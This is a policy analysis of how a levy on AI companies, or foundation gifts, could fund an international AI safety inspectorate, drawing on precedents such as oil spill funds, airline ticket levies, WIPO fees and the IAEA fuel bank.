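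A low levy on revenue could fund the example body. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Nobody has audited either figure. If they are right, the two companies have combined annualised revenue of about $135 billion. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise about $135 million, and raising the full $300 million would take about 0.22 per cent. Of that $300 million, OpenAI would owe about $156 million and Anthropic about $144 million.

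When a company is growing, its booked revenue is lower than its run rate. If monthly revenue doubles at a steady pace over a year, revenue for that year is about 72 per cent of the final run rate. The two companies' $135 billion run rate would then correspond to $97 billion in booked revenue, and the example body would need a levy rate of 0.31 per cent. The levy should be based on audited revenue, so its initial rate would have to be higher than one calculated from run rates.

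The table compares a levy on AI revenue with a levy on total revenue. For AI revenue, it uses run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic and illustrative figures for other companies that develop or sell advanced AI. For the conglomerates' total revenue, it uses rounded 2025 figures. "Chinese companies" means Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

| Company | AI revenue | Bill on AI revenue (0.13%) | Total revenue | Bill on total revenue (0.021%) |
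|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $70 billion | $91 million | $70 billion | $15 million |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $85 million | $65 billion | $14 million |
| Microsoft | $40 billion | $52 million | $280 billion | $59 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $30 billion | $39 million | $400 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $10 billion | $13 million | $200 billion | $42 million |
| Chinese companies | $15 billion | $20 million | $400 billion | $85 million |
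| **Total** | **$230 billion** | **$300 million** | **$1,415 billion** | **$300 million** |

OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay 59 per cent of a levy on AI revenue, but less than 10 per cent of a levy on total revenue. With a levy on total revenue, most of the money for inspecting AI would come from advertising, shopping and office software. Without the Chinese companies, the rate of a levy on AI revenue would rise only from 0.13 to 0.14 per cent. If states paid according to the UN scale instead, China's absence would remove a fifth of the budget.

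### Finding AI revenue inside a conglomerate

The AI revenue of a company like Google is hard to isolate because most of its customers don't buy AI separately. Google shows AI-written answers next to search advertisements, and its invoices don't divide the advertiser's payment between the two. Meta uses AI models to choose which advertisements people see. Microsoft sells AI assistants together with office software and sets the price of each part.

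That gives Microsoft some room to move revenue. If it sells software for $20 and an AI assistant for $10, it could charge $25 for the software and $5 for the assistant, and the customer would pay the same. Moving $10 billion of revenue in this way would save $13 million at a rate of 0.13 per cent. The saving is small for such a large company, but changing a price list costs very little.

Selling through a cloud provider creates the opposite problem, because the levy may count the same money twice. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use another company's model, and the provider passes $60 to the developer. The two companies report $160 in revenue from a $100 sale. The levy could let the provider deduct the $60 from its revenue, but only if the developer is also subject to the levy. Without that condition, developers would have a reason to license their models to a company exempt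 under the threshold and sell through it.

Ofcom faces a similar problem because many companies earn money from both regulated and unregulated services, so it lets them divide their revenue on a just and reasonable basis. Companies could dispute what counts as just and reasonable, but Ofcom's rate is so low that few would gain much from a lawsuit. An AI levy could borrow the EU's rule on missing accounts and presume that all of a product's revenue comes from AI unless the company documents a different share. Microsoft would then have to justify the prices it lists, so the overseer wouldn't have to disprove them.

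In New York, too, what each company pays will depend largely on how the regulator divides the costs. The RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, charges the costs of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to large frontier developers in pro rata shares. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and the five American companies in the table pay for it. Equal shares would be $2 million each. If the department based the shares on AI revenue, OpenAI would pay $3.3 million and Meta $0.5 million. If it used total revenue, OpenAI would pay $0.7 million and Meta $2 million.

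### Computing power, tokens, models and shares

A levy on computing power would match the risks inspectors worry about more closely than a levy on revenue, because a developer can train a dangerous model long before selling it. If the companies that owe the levy run 10 million AI chips all year, or 87.6 billion chip-hours, a charge of about a third of a cent per chip-hour would raise $300 million. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that charge adds 0.17 per cent to the developer's computing costs.

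Chips differ in speed, so the overseer would have to convert chip-hours to a common unit and revise the conversion with each new generation of chips. The levy would also apply to computing that makes AI safer, because a developer would pay the same rate on chip-hours used for safety tests as on those used for training. An exemption for safety work would fix that, but companies would then call as much of their work as possible safety research.

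Tokens are easy to count because developers already bill for them, but a fixed charge per token would weigh most heavily on cheap models. If developers processed 300 quadrillion tokens a year, the example body would need to charge a tenth of a cent per million tokens. That would add 0.01 per cent to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens, but 1 per cent to one that costs 10 cents. The expensive models are usually the more capable ones, so most of the burden would fall on systems that need less inspection. Counting only the tokens that customers buy would also miss those used by AI agents inside the developer's own laboratory.

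In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "token tax" to share AI's gains with people who lose their jobs. It would take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue a company earns from its model. Despite the name, it would tax revenue rather than tokens, which avoids the problem with cheap models.

The French developer Mistral has proposed a levy to support culture in Europe. It would charge companies, wherever they are based, on their sales in Europe. Foreign developers would pay the same rate as Mistral, so the levy wouldn't drive developers abroad. An AI safety levy could use the same base, but it wouldn't cover models that a company keeps for internal use, and neither would Ofcom's method.

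A fee per model is simple when the overseer does a similar amount of work on each model. In the example body's budget, testing costs $4 million per model for 30 models. A $4 million fee would cover testing, and a $10 million fee would cover the whole budget. But a company could combine three releases into one large release and pay a single fee, which would give the testers one very complicated model to examine.

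A levy could combine a fee per model with a measure of use, as European financial regulation does. The European Banking Authority checks the models that firms use to calculate the collateral for certain derivatives. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on fees to validate pro forma models* explains that each firm pays an annual fee for each model, in proportion to the average value of the contracts it uses the model for. Some firms complained that calculating an exact 12-month average would be needlessly expensive, so the European Commission proposed two ways to estimate it. A levy on AI use could also accept estimates, because more precise token counts would raise very little extra money.

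Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taxing AI companies in shares instead of cash. A public body with shares benefits from a company's growth even before the company makes a profit, which may suit a fund that shares AI's wealth with citizens. For a safety body, owning shares would be a serious problem because it could lose money by warning the public about a company. If the example body held 1 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, it could cover its budget by selling 3 per cent of its shares each year. But if it published a warning that cut the company's value by a fifth, it would lose $2 billion, nearly seven years' budget.

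### Fixed rates and yearly recovery of costs

A fixed levy on revenue creates a milder form of the same conflict. Suppose the levy is 0.22 per cent and the example body recommends a pause in the release of new models. If the pause reduces the companies' combined revenue by 30 per cent, the body loses $90 million, more than the cost of its inspections and security together. If it doesn't recommend a pause and revenue doubles, its income doubles to $600 million. Its staff may well be honest enough to recommend the pause anyway, but the funding arrangement shouldn't rely on that.

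Setting the budget first and calculating the rate from it removes most of this conflict. Members approve a budget of $300 million, and the overseer divides it by the companies' combined revenue to get the rate. If revenue falls by 30 per cent, the rate rises from 0.22 to 0.32 per cent and the body still gets $300 million. Its income would be at risk only if the industry shrank so much that the companies could not pay.

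Cost recovery also helps a developer that slows down on its own. Suppose OpenAI holds back a model and its revenue halves to $35 billion, while Anthropic's stays at $65 billion. OpenAI's bill falls from $156 million to $105 million, and Anthropic's rises from $144 million to $195 million. OpenAI's $51 million saving is small beside its $35 billion of lost sales, but the levy at least doesn't penalize it for being cautious.

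The main weakness of cost recovery is that the overseer can spend money that companies have to provide. The European Commission had the equivalent of 138 full-time staff on fee-funded work in 2025, and it plans to have 270 in 2027, according to its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026). The increase may be justified, since the Commission opened 19 formal proceedings between 2023 and the end of 2025, but the companies paying for it can't refuse. Somebody other than the overseer should therefore approve the total. In the EU, the estimate goes into the annual budget, and the Commission has to report what it actually spent.

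The Commission tends to overestimate its costs, at least while it is hiring. It expected to spend €58.2 million on fee-funded work in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because new staff arrived late. It keeps the surplus and deducts it from companies' later bills. For 2027 it expects to spend €58.5 million, so it will subtract the €15.7 million surplus and charge companies €42.9 million. A new AI inspectorate would probably have a surplus in its first years for the same reason, and could put part of it into a reserve before reducing companies' bills.

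The overseer also has to decide which costs the levy covers. In 2025, the Commission spent another €3.6 million from the EU budget on related work, such as general guidance and monitoring of national laws. By the same logic, companies could pay for the example body's testing and inspection, and governments could pay for the scientific panel, which reviews research for everyone.

### Paying for oversight or changing behaviour

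The rate of a levy that pays for oversight depends on what the overseer spends. A tax meant to change behaviour should instead be set according to the harm that behaviour does to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who argued that people should pay for such harm.

Suppose a new model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A Pigouvian tax on its release would equal the expected damage, $10 million. If better security cut the chance to one in 100,000, the tax would fall to $1 million, so the developer would gain by spending up to $9 million on that security. In practice, nobody can estimate these chances with any confidence. An overseer funded by this tax would also lose 90 per cent of its income once all developers had improved their security, although it would still have to check that they maintained it.

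A tax for general spending is usually much larger than a levy for a specific purpose. Butler (2026), in *EU Says Blocwide Digital Tax Could Bring In €5B Per Year*, reported the Commission's estimate that a 3 per cent tax on digital services would bring the EU budget €5 billion ($5.8 billion) a year, about 90 times the 2025 platform fee. A rate of 0.16 per cent on the same base would fund the example body. A finance ministry might see how much more the base could yield and turn a safety levy into ordinary revenue. A legal limit on the total raised, tied to the overseer's approved budget, would make that harder.

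An oversight levy can still include a modest incentive. The example body could multiply the revenue of companies that fail an inspection by 1.2 and that of companies that pass by 0.8, then divide the budget as before. If OpenAI failed and Anthropic passed, OpenAI would owe $185 million instead of $156 million, and Anthropic $115 million instead of $144 million. The body's income would not change, so it would gain nothing by failing a company. But each inspection would affect two companies' bills by about $30 million, and their lawyers would contest the results. It would be wiser to leave the incentive out until inspectors have standards that hold up in court.

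### What a levy does to companies

Opponents often argue that a levy entrenches large companies, and a fixed fee per model does. At $10 million per model, a company with revenue of $500 million and one release would pay 2 per cent of its revenue, while a company with $70 billion and five releases would pay 0.07 per cent. A levy proportional to revenue avoids this, and exempting revenue below a threshold favours small companies. A new developer with $600 million in revenue would owe $1.3 million at 0.22 per cent, or $220,000 if the levy covered only revenue above $500 million.

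The cost of complying with inspections is more likely than the levy to entrench large companies, because a small company needs nearly as many lawyers and security staff as a large one to prepare for a visit. That cost comes from the inspection rules, so small companies would still bear it if taxes rather than a levy funded the inspectors.

Companies would probably pass some of the levy on to customers. When Britain introduced a 2 per cent tax on digital services in 2020, Google added 2 per cent to the price of advertisements shown there. A levy of 0.22 per cent, passed on in full, would add about 4 cents to a $20 monthly subscription and $220 to a business customer's annual bill of $100,000. A company that competes with developers that don't pay the levy may have to absorb even these small amounts.

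Supporters of a levy often say that AI companies should pay for the risks they create. If companies raise prices by the full amount of the levy, their customers pay instead of their shareholders. This has little effect on the overseer's budget, but it does affect the supporters' argument. Charging customers is still arguably fairer than charging taxpayers in countries that have no frontier developer.

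## Collecting a levy across borders

The European Commission and Ofcom can make technology companies pay because courts will enforce their bills. An international body has no courts, territory or power to tax, so it needs another way to collect a levy. A treaty can require companies to pay the body directly and leave governments to enforce the debt. States can collect the money and pass it on, or the body can charge for something that companies need and can't easily get elsewhere. All three methods are in use, though mostly to raise much less than $300 million a year.

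### Billing oil companies for spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay the victims of tanker spills. The main fund bills every company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments report each receiver's name and tonnage. The member states decide how much money the fund needs, and the fund divides this by the total tonnage to get a rate per tonne.

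In November 2025 the members set a levy of £8 million for administration and smaller claims, about half a penny per tonne on 1.4 billion tonnes of oil. They added £26.5 million for three large spills, for a total of £34.5 million ($46 million), according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years owes about £236,000. At $70 a barrel, that is roughly 0.006 per cent of the value of the oil it received in one year.

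For a large spill, each company's share depends on the oil it received in the year before the spill, so it can't reduce its bill by importing less afterwards. The fund returns any money left after settling all the claims. After the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, the fund collected £118 million and later returned £51.2 million. An AI body could pay for the investigation of a major incident by similarly charging developers according to their revenue in the year before the incident.

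This method suits irregular costs better than salaries. The main fund has levied about £780 million since 1996, an average of £26 million a year, but its levy for administration and smaller claims was zero in 2020 and £13 million in 2024.

The fund depends on governments to tell it whom to bill, and some don't. At the end of 2025, 30 members had not completed their reports, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). The Dominican Republic had not done so for 26 years. If a state is two or more reports behind, or its companies are two or more years behind on payments, the fund can withhold compensation from that state's public authorities. It still pays other claimants, such as fishermen and hotel owners. The rule applied to 16 states at the end of 2025, but it puts little pressure on a government that doesn't expect a spill.

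In 2023 the members therefore allowed the fund's director to bill companies based on estimates. The fund estimated the oil receipts of six states, invited their governments to correct the figures, and sent invoices in March 2025 where it had received no reply. An AI body would find its payers more easily, since frontier developers are few and well known. It would still need the power to estimate revenue, because a company could withhold or understate its figures.

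The main fund has 123 member states, but the United States is only an observer and China's membership covers only Hong Kong, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The fund can operate without them because it compensates only for damage in member states, so non-members get no free protection. An AI inspectorate would protect non-members too, and without the United States and China it would lack access to most of the laboratories it is meant to inspect.

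Sanctions can also stop willing payers, and have prevented Iran from paying its contributions to an oil spill fund, according to *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* in Lloyd's List. The fund has waived the interest due since 2023 and still covers spills in Iran. An AI body that billed Chinese developers under American sanctions might face the same problem, so its treaty should let companies pay in more than one currency and through more than one bank.

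### Adding a charge to airline tickets

In July 2006, France began charging air passengers a small levy to help pay for Unitaid, an agency that helps poorer countries get treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. No treaty required it to do so. Chile, South Korea and several African countries introduced levies of their own, while Britain, another founder of Unitaid, paid from its aid budget.

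Airlines add the levy to the ticket price and pay it to the government of the country the flight leaves from. Every airline on a route pays the same rate, so the levy doesn't favour foreign airlines. France exempts passengers who are only changing planes, which protects its airports from losing transfer traffic to other countries.

The UN Secretary-General's figure of over $2.5 billion since 2006 averages about $125 million a year, or 42 per cent of the example body's budget. France has supplied by far the largest share. A few willing states can therefore raise a substantial sum without a global agreement, if they charge something that can't easily move abroad.

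However, the money passes through finance ministries, which have other uses for it. France capped the amount going to development at €210 million a year and spent the excess on other things. In March 2025 it raised the tax on an economy ticket within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40, mainly to reduce its budget deficit, and global health doesn't get a proportional increase. An AI body's funding would be safer if companies paid it directly, as oil companies pay the spill fund.

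### Charging for access to viruses

Influenza vaccine manufacturers need samples of new viruses, which they get through a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Vaccine, drug and test manufacturers that use this network pay WHO a total of $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The money pays for preparing countries for a pandemic, responding to one and running the scheme.

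The scheme is based on a resolution that WHO's members adopted unanimously in 2011, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. A resolution cannot bind companies, so WHO uses contracts. It has signed more than 100 supply contracts with companies and research institutions that receive samples, which secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO has also collected $350 million from manufacturers. Huvos, in *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat*, calls the scheme the only functioning global system of its kind in public health.

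Governments have been trying to build a similar system for other dangerous pathogens. They adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left an annex to set the rules for sharing pathogens and the benefits that manufacturers would provide in return. The annex was still unfinished after a ninth round of talks in November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March and aim to finish by May 2027. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

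It is hard to make a manufacturer sign a contract for a genetic sequence that anyone can download anonymously, and a sequence may now be all the manufacturer needs. In January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had published online, without needing a physical sample. The new system is meant to cover sequence data as well as samples, and in September its negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

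An AI safety body has little it could safely withhold from companies that don't pay. Withholding a warning about a dangerous system would put the public at risk, and selling test questions would let developers train their models to pass. Test results are the only thing it could sell without harming its own work.

### Selling a service, as the patent system does

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, earns most of its income from fees on international patent applications. An inventor who wants patents in several countries can file one such application instead of applying to every country at once, and usually gets 30 months from the first filing to decide where to continue. National patent offices still decide whether to grant the patents. WIPO's basic fee is 1,330 Swiss francs (about $1,700), which the inventor's own patent office usually collects and passes on.

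Applicants filed about 274,000 international patent applications in 2024. Fees for these applications, trademarks and designs bring WIPO close to 500 million Swiss francs (roughly $600 million) a year, while its member states contribute less than 20 million francs. American and Chinese companies are the biggest users, and they pay without the threat of punishment because the service saves them money or at least delays their spending.

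An AI body could sell a safety test that all its members accept. If 20 countries each require their own test of a new model, and each test costs the developer $500,000 in fees and staff time, the developer spends $10 million. If the body charged its cost of $4 million per model for one shared test, the developer would save $6 million.

The saving exists only if those countries require a test and accept the body's result instead of running their own. Hardly any country requires a test. The example body would also have perhaps ten customers, whereas WIPO has tens of thousands, so the body would lose $24 million if one developer released six fewer models in a year. Test fees could therefore pay for outside laboratories and computing, which the body can scale down, but they are a poor way to pay permanent staff.

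### The shipping charge that governments keep postponing

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) came close to creating a far larger charge. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework, under which large ships would pay $100 or $380 per tonne of greenhouse gas emissions above a limit, depending on how far they exceeded it. Outside estimates suggest the charge would have raised around $10 billion a year, more than 30 times the example body's budget. The money would have been used to reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change.

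The framework still needed formal adoption in October 2025. President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted for it, and Saudi Arabia and Russia also opposed it, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Delegates voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year (Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell, 2025).

The extra year did not bring agreement. By May 2026, 55 countries had spoken in favour of the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. Five more days of talks in late November failed to settle the differences. The IMO then postponed a possible vote, so members cannot adopt the framework before 2027, PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports. *IMO Net-Zero Framework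 Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, on 3 December, governments were about to reopen the emissions targets and parts of the pricing system. The committee had yet to approve its final report, but the expected start had slipped from 2027 to 2029.

Several delegations also raised a legal objection, arguing that the part of the shipping treaty that the framework would amend doesn't allow mandatory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The founders of an AI body could avoid this argument by writing the levy into its founding treaty.

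A clear legal basis would not have satisfied the United States, which was reportedly open to a deal starting in 2029 as long as it avoided a carbon tax. Many shipping companies wanted a global rule, but that did not help much either. According to Schuler, 107 shipping organisations had urged governments to agree on a workable framework because the alternative was a patchwork of national and regional rules. AI companies may well ask for an international levy for the same reason, but their support would not stop their own government from blocking it.

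### When the thing being charged loses its value

Governments did adopt a levy for the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies could earn carbon credits by cutting emissions in developing countries. The Fund received 2 per cent of the credits from most projects and sold them.

A credit was worth more than €20 at its peak in 2008 but less than €1 by 2013, because European demand had collapsed while projects kept producing credits. The Fund had raised about $190 million from credits by the end of 2012, but only about $10 million over the next four years. It has depended on donors since then. Like the example body, it aims to raise $300 million a year, but donors pledged only about $135 million at each of the 2024 and 2025 climate conferences.

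Recalculating the rate each year to fit the budget would not have saved the Adaptation Fund. After credit prices fell by 95 per cent, the Fund would have needed 40 per cent of all credits to raise what 2 per cent had raised before. AI revenue could also fall sharply if investors lost confidence or competition drove prices down, but a levy of 0.13 per cent could rise much further. If revenue fell by 90 per cent, the rate would have to be 1.3 per cent to raise the same amount.

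### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

A digital services tax charges large technology companies on their revenue from a country's users, even if they have no office there. Most of the companies that pay these taxes are American, and US administrations of both parties have called the taxes discriminatory.

Canada adopted a 3 per cent digital services tax in 2024, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over it. Two days later, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. Canada exports roughly C$600 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra tariff of a quarter of a per cent would have come to about as much as the tax. Canada probably made the right decision for its economy.

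Britain, however, kept its 2 per cent tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, and still collects about £800 million a year. American companies also pay much of the EU's platform supervision fee, and so far they have fought it mainly in court. So the United States does not force every country to drop every charge, although it is hard to predict which ones it will tolerate.

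The threats have become more severe. In June 2026 Trump said that any country imposing a digital services tax would immediately face a 100 per cent tariff on all its goods, overriding existing trade agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. He may not be able to act that fast, because in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. The trade law his administration is now turning to requires an investigation, public comment and a hearing, as Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains. In November the administration used that law to propose tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, over industrial policy.

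Even a slower tariff would cost far more than a safety levy would raise. The EU exported over €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on those goods by one percentage point would cost more than €5 billion a year, about 20 times the example body's budget.

Coordination between countries doesn't necessarily help. More than 140 countries had committed to a corporate tax reform led by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One part would let countries tax some of a multinational's profits according to where its customers are. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, that part has stalled, mainly over American objections, and the other part, a global minimum tax, is going ahead without covering American multinationals.

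### Why some charges survive

| Scheme | Approximate income per year | Who bills the payer | Why the payer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spill fund | $35 million | The fund | It lands oil in a member state |
| Airline ticket levy | $125 million | Airlines, for governments | The flight leaves from a participating country |
| Influenza framework | $28 million | WHO | It uses WHO's laboratory network |
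| International patent system | $600 million | Patent offices and WIPO | Filing separately costs more at the start |

These four schemes charge for something that somebody already records, such as a cargo, a ticket or an application. Each has a narrow purpose and does not need to change how the payers behave. The shipping charge was meant to change behaviour, so it had to be high enough to burden the payers. Digital services taxes go into general budgets, which makes it easy for American officials to describe them as foreign governments taking American profits for themselves.

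The small schemes may also have survived because they weren't worth fighting, which is less encouraging for AI. A $300 million levy would be nearly nine times the oil fund's average, and American companies would pay more than 90 per cent of it if it were based on worldwide AI revenue. But Britain's digital services tax raises over three times as much as the example body needs, so size alone doesn't decide whether a charge survives.

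The oil funds once used a temporary cap to limit how much a member country's companies paid. When their supplementary fund, which covers the largest spills, began collecting contributions in 2006, Japan's companies received 31.6 per cent of the oil, but their share of contributions was capped at 20 per cent. Companies elsewhere paid the difference until the fund had grown. A similar cap wouldn't work for AI. If American companies paid only 20 per cent, or $60 million, Chinese companies would have to pay the other $240 million, which is 1.6 per cent of the earlier illustrative figure of $15 billion for their AI revenue.

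### How an AI levy could work

The most promising design for an AI levy combines the oil fund's direct billing with the ticket levy's territorial base. The institution's founding treaty would create a levy on AI sold to customers in member countries, whatever the seller's nationality, and limit the total to the institution's approved budget. Each member country would pass a law making the institution's bills enforceable in its own courts.

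Every company above the revenue threshold would send one annual return to a levy office within the body, listing its AI revenue by the customer's country. Much of this information already exists. About 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and many require foreign sellers of online services to charge it to local consumers. In the EU, a foreign seller can file one VAT return for all 27 countries with a single tax authority, which divides the money among them.

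Sales to businesses are harder to locate, because a German bank could buy its AI subscriptions through an American subsidiary. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, this would avoid $30,000 in levy on a $10 million contract, which is hardly enough to justify changing how the bank buys them. The treaty could use the billing address for small contracts and the users' place of work for large ones. All members would have to use the same definition of AI revenue, since otherwise a company could owe the levy twice on one sale and nothing on another.

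The company's own auditor would certify the return, and the tax authorities of two member states would check a sample of returns against VAT records. Tax records are confidential, so national laws would have to permit this use. The body's inspectors should not be involved in checking returns, because a dispute over an invoice could make a company less cooperative during a laboratory visit. If a company failed to file, the levy office would send a bill based on market estimates and VAT data, and the company would have to prove that it owed less.

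The levy office would then bill the company, which would pay the body directly, so no finance ministry could cap or divert the money. If the company refused, the member state where it had the most sales would sue on the body's behalf. Courts could order the company's large business customers to pay part of their next invoice to the body instead. With ten staff at $200,000 each, the levy office would cost $2 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what it collected.

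### If the United States or China stays out

The levy's base shrinks if a large market does not join, but American companies still pay the levy on their sales in member countries. Suppose, for illustration, that customers in the United States account for $115 billion of the $230 billion in the earlier example, customers in China for $15 billion and everyone else for $100 billion. The table shows the rate needed to raise $300 million, and how much it would add to a $20 subscription in a member country if companies passed it on in full.

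| Who joins | Revenue covered | Rate needed | Added to a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $230 billion | 0.13% | 3 cents |
| All but China | $215 billion | 0.14% | 3 cents |
| All but the United States | $115 billion | 0.26% | 5 cents |
| All but both | $100 billion | 0.30% | 6 cents |
| A smaller group of countries | $40 billion | 0.75% | 15 cents |

Without either country, the rate rises to 0.30 per cent, but no member government has to contribute more from its own budget, as it would under the UN scale. The members could keep the rate at 0.13 per cent by charging companies' worldwide revenue, as Ofcom does. But the levy would then cover American companies' sales to American customers, which would give the American government a much stronger argument for retaliation, so the higher rate on a smaller base is the better choice.

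Some Chinese developers release their models as free downloads, which produce no revenue to charge. A company that runs such a model for paying customers in a member country would owe the levy on those sales, even if it had no part in training the model.

Collecting money across borders is also easier than inspecting laboratories across them. A levy on sales in Germany can pay for inspectors, but it can't get them into a laboratory in California. Members could refuse to let a company sell a model until inspectors had examined it, but that would demand much more of the company than a 0.30 per cent levy.

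### How much power market access gives

A company has little reason to leave a market over a levy on its sales there. By leaving, it would avoid the levy but lose its margin on those sales, meaning the share it keeps after the direct costs of serving customers. It should therefore stay whenever that margin is larger than the levy rate. With a levy of 0.3 per cent, a company that sells $20 billion worth of AI in member countries and keeps 20 per cent would save $60 million by leaving but lose $4 billion.

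For a levy on worldwide revenue *B*, the company stays only if *mS* is larger than *rB*. With a rate of 0.13 per cent and the same 20 per cent margin, member countries must account for more than 0.65 per cent of its revenue. For a company with revenue of $70 billion, that is $455 million. A large group of countries would easily exceed this share, but a few small ones might not.

The threat to close a market has worked before. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and adding age checks. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. A government that cut off a major AI supplier today would disrupt its own hospitals, banks and software companies, so companies may doubt that it would do so over an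 unpaid levy. Interest charges, payments withheld by customers and exclusion from public contracts would be more believable penalties. A ban on new sales could follow.

Companies sometimes hold products back because of regulation. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its models that handle both images and text, and blamed unpredictable rules. This suggests that companies would be more likely to leave a market over inspections than over the levy, so members should not assume that a company willing to pay will also accept inspections.

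Market access gives members power over companies but very little over the companies' home government. If the United States threatened tariffs, some members would probably stop collecting, as Canada did. The treaty could plan for that by letting a member suspend the levy and pay the missing amount from its own budget. A country whose customers bought 10 per cent of the AI covered by the levy would then owe $30 million a year. That would cost any large exporter less than a trade war, and the United States would have no tax on its companies to retaliate against.

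## Gifts from foundations, wealthy donors and companies

Foundations and wealthy donors can pay for a new body sooner than governments can, because they need neither a treaty nor a vote in parliament. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, point out that foundations helped to fund the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, so it didn't have to wait for member states' contributions. Donors can also more easily try something that may fail, since they don't have to face voters. But an inspectorate has to pay salaries every year for decades, and few donors want to fund that.

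### How Warren Buffett started a nuclear fuel bank

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A country that enriches its own uranium can use the same technology to make material for bombs, so the IAEA wanted to give countries less reason to enrich their own. One idea, which governments had discussed for decades, was an international reserve that a country could buy from if its usual supplier cut it off.

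In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to start such a reserve. Member states had to contribute another $100 million, and the IAEA had to approve the plan. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), its co-chairman, Sam Nunn, first suggested that states match the gift dollar for dollar. Buffett wanted them to give two dollars for each of his, so that governments would do more than express support. He also set a two-year deadline, because an open-ended offer would have put no pressure on governments and tied up the early pledges.

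| Donor | Date of pledge | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Warren Buffett, through NTI | September 2006 | $50 million |
| United States | December 2007 | $50 million |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | up to €24.4 million (about $32 million) |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million |

Kuwait's pledge met the financial condition and brought the total to about $157 million, according to NTI's *Warren E. Buffett*. The pledge came six months after the original deadline, but NTI had shown progress, and Buffett eventually agreed to three one-year extensions. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

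Raising the money for the bank took two and a half years, and the first uranium arrived ten and a half years after that, in October 2019. Kazakhstan offered to host the bank in 2011 but did not sign an agreement with the IAEA on matters such as safety and security standards until 2015. The storage building opened in August 2017. *Warren Buffett Backs Nuclear Fuel Bank In Kazakhstan* (Welna, 2017), published that month, put Buffett's share of the funding at about a third.

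Part of the delay arose because some governments feared that the bank was a first step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium. A private American organisation was also an awkward sponsor. NTI's president and a colleague had credentials for the 2010 board meeting but listened from an empty office elsewhere in the building. NTI had also let the IAEA decide where the bank would be and which countries could buy from it. A donor to an AI inspectorate would be wise to leave such decisions to the inspectorate, since governments are unlikely to accept a billionaire's rules on which laboratories to inspect.

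NTI's *International IAEA LEU Bank* credits the pledge with ending years of stagnation. NTI is not a neutral source, but the dates support its claim. Governments had discussed the idea for decades without paying for it, then contributed about $107 million within two and a half years of the offer.

### When a gift brings in states and when it lets them off

An ordinary matching gift would not persuade states to pay in the earlier ten-state example, where $10 of spending is worth only $3 to each state. If a donor added 50 cents to every dollar, the ratio in Buffett's offer, a $10 payment would fund $15 of safety spending, worth only $4.50 to the state that paid. The donor would have to add more than $2.33 per dollar for a state acting alone to gain more than it paid.

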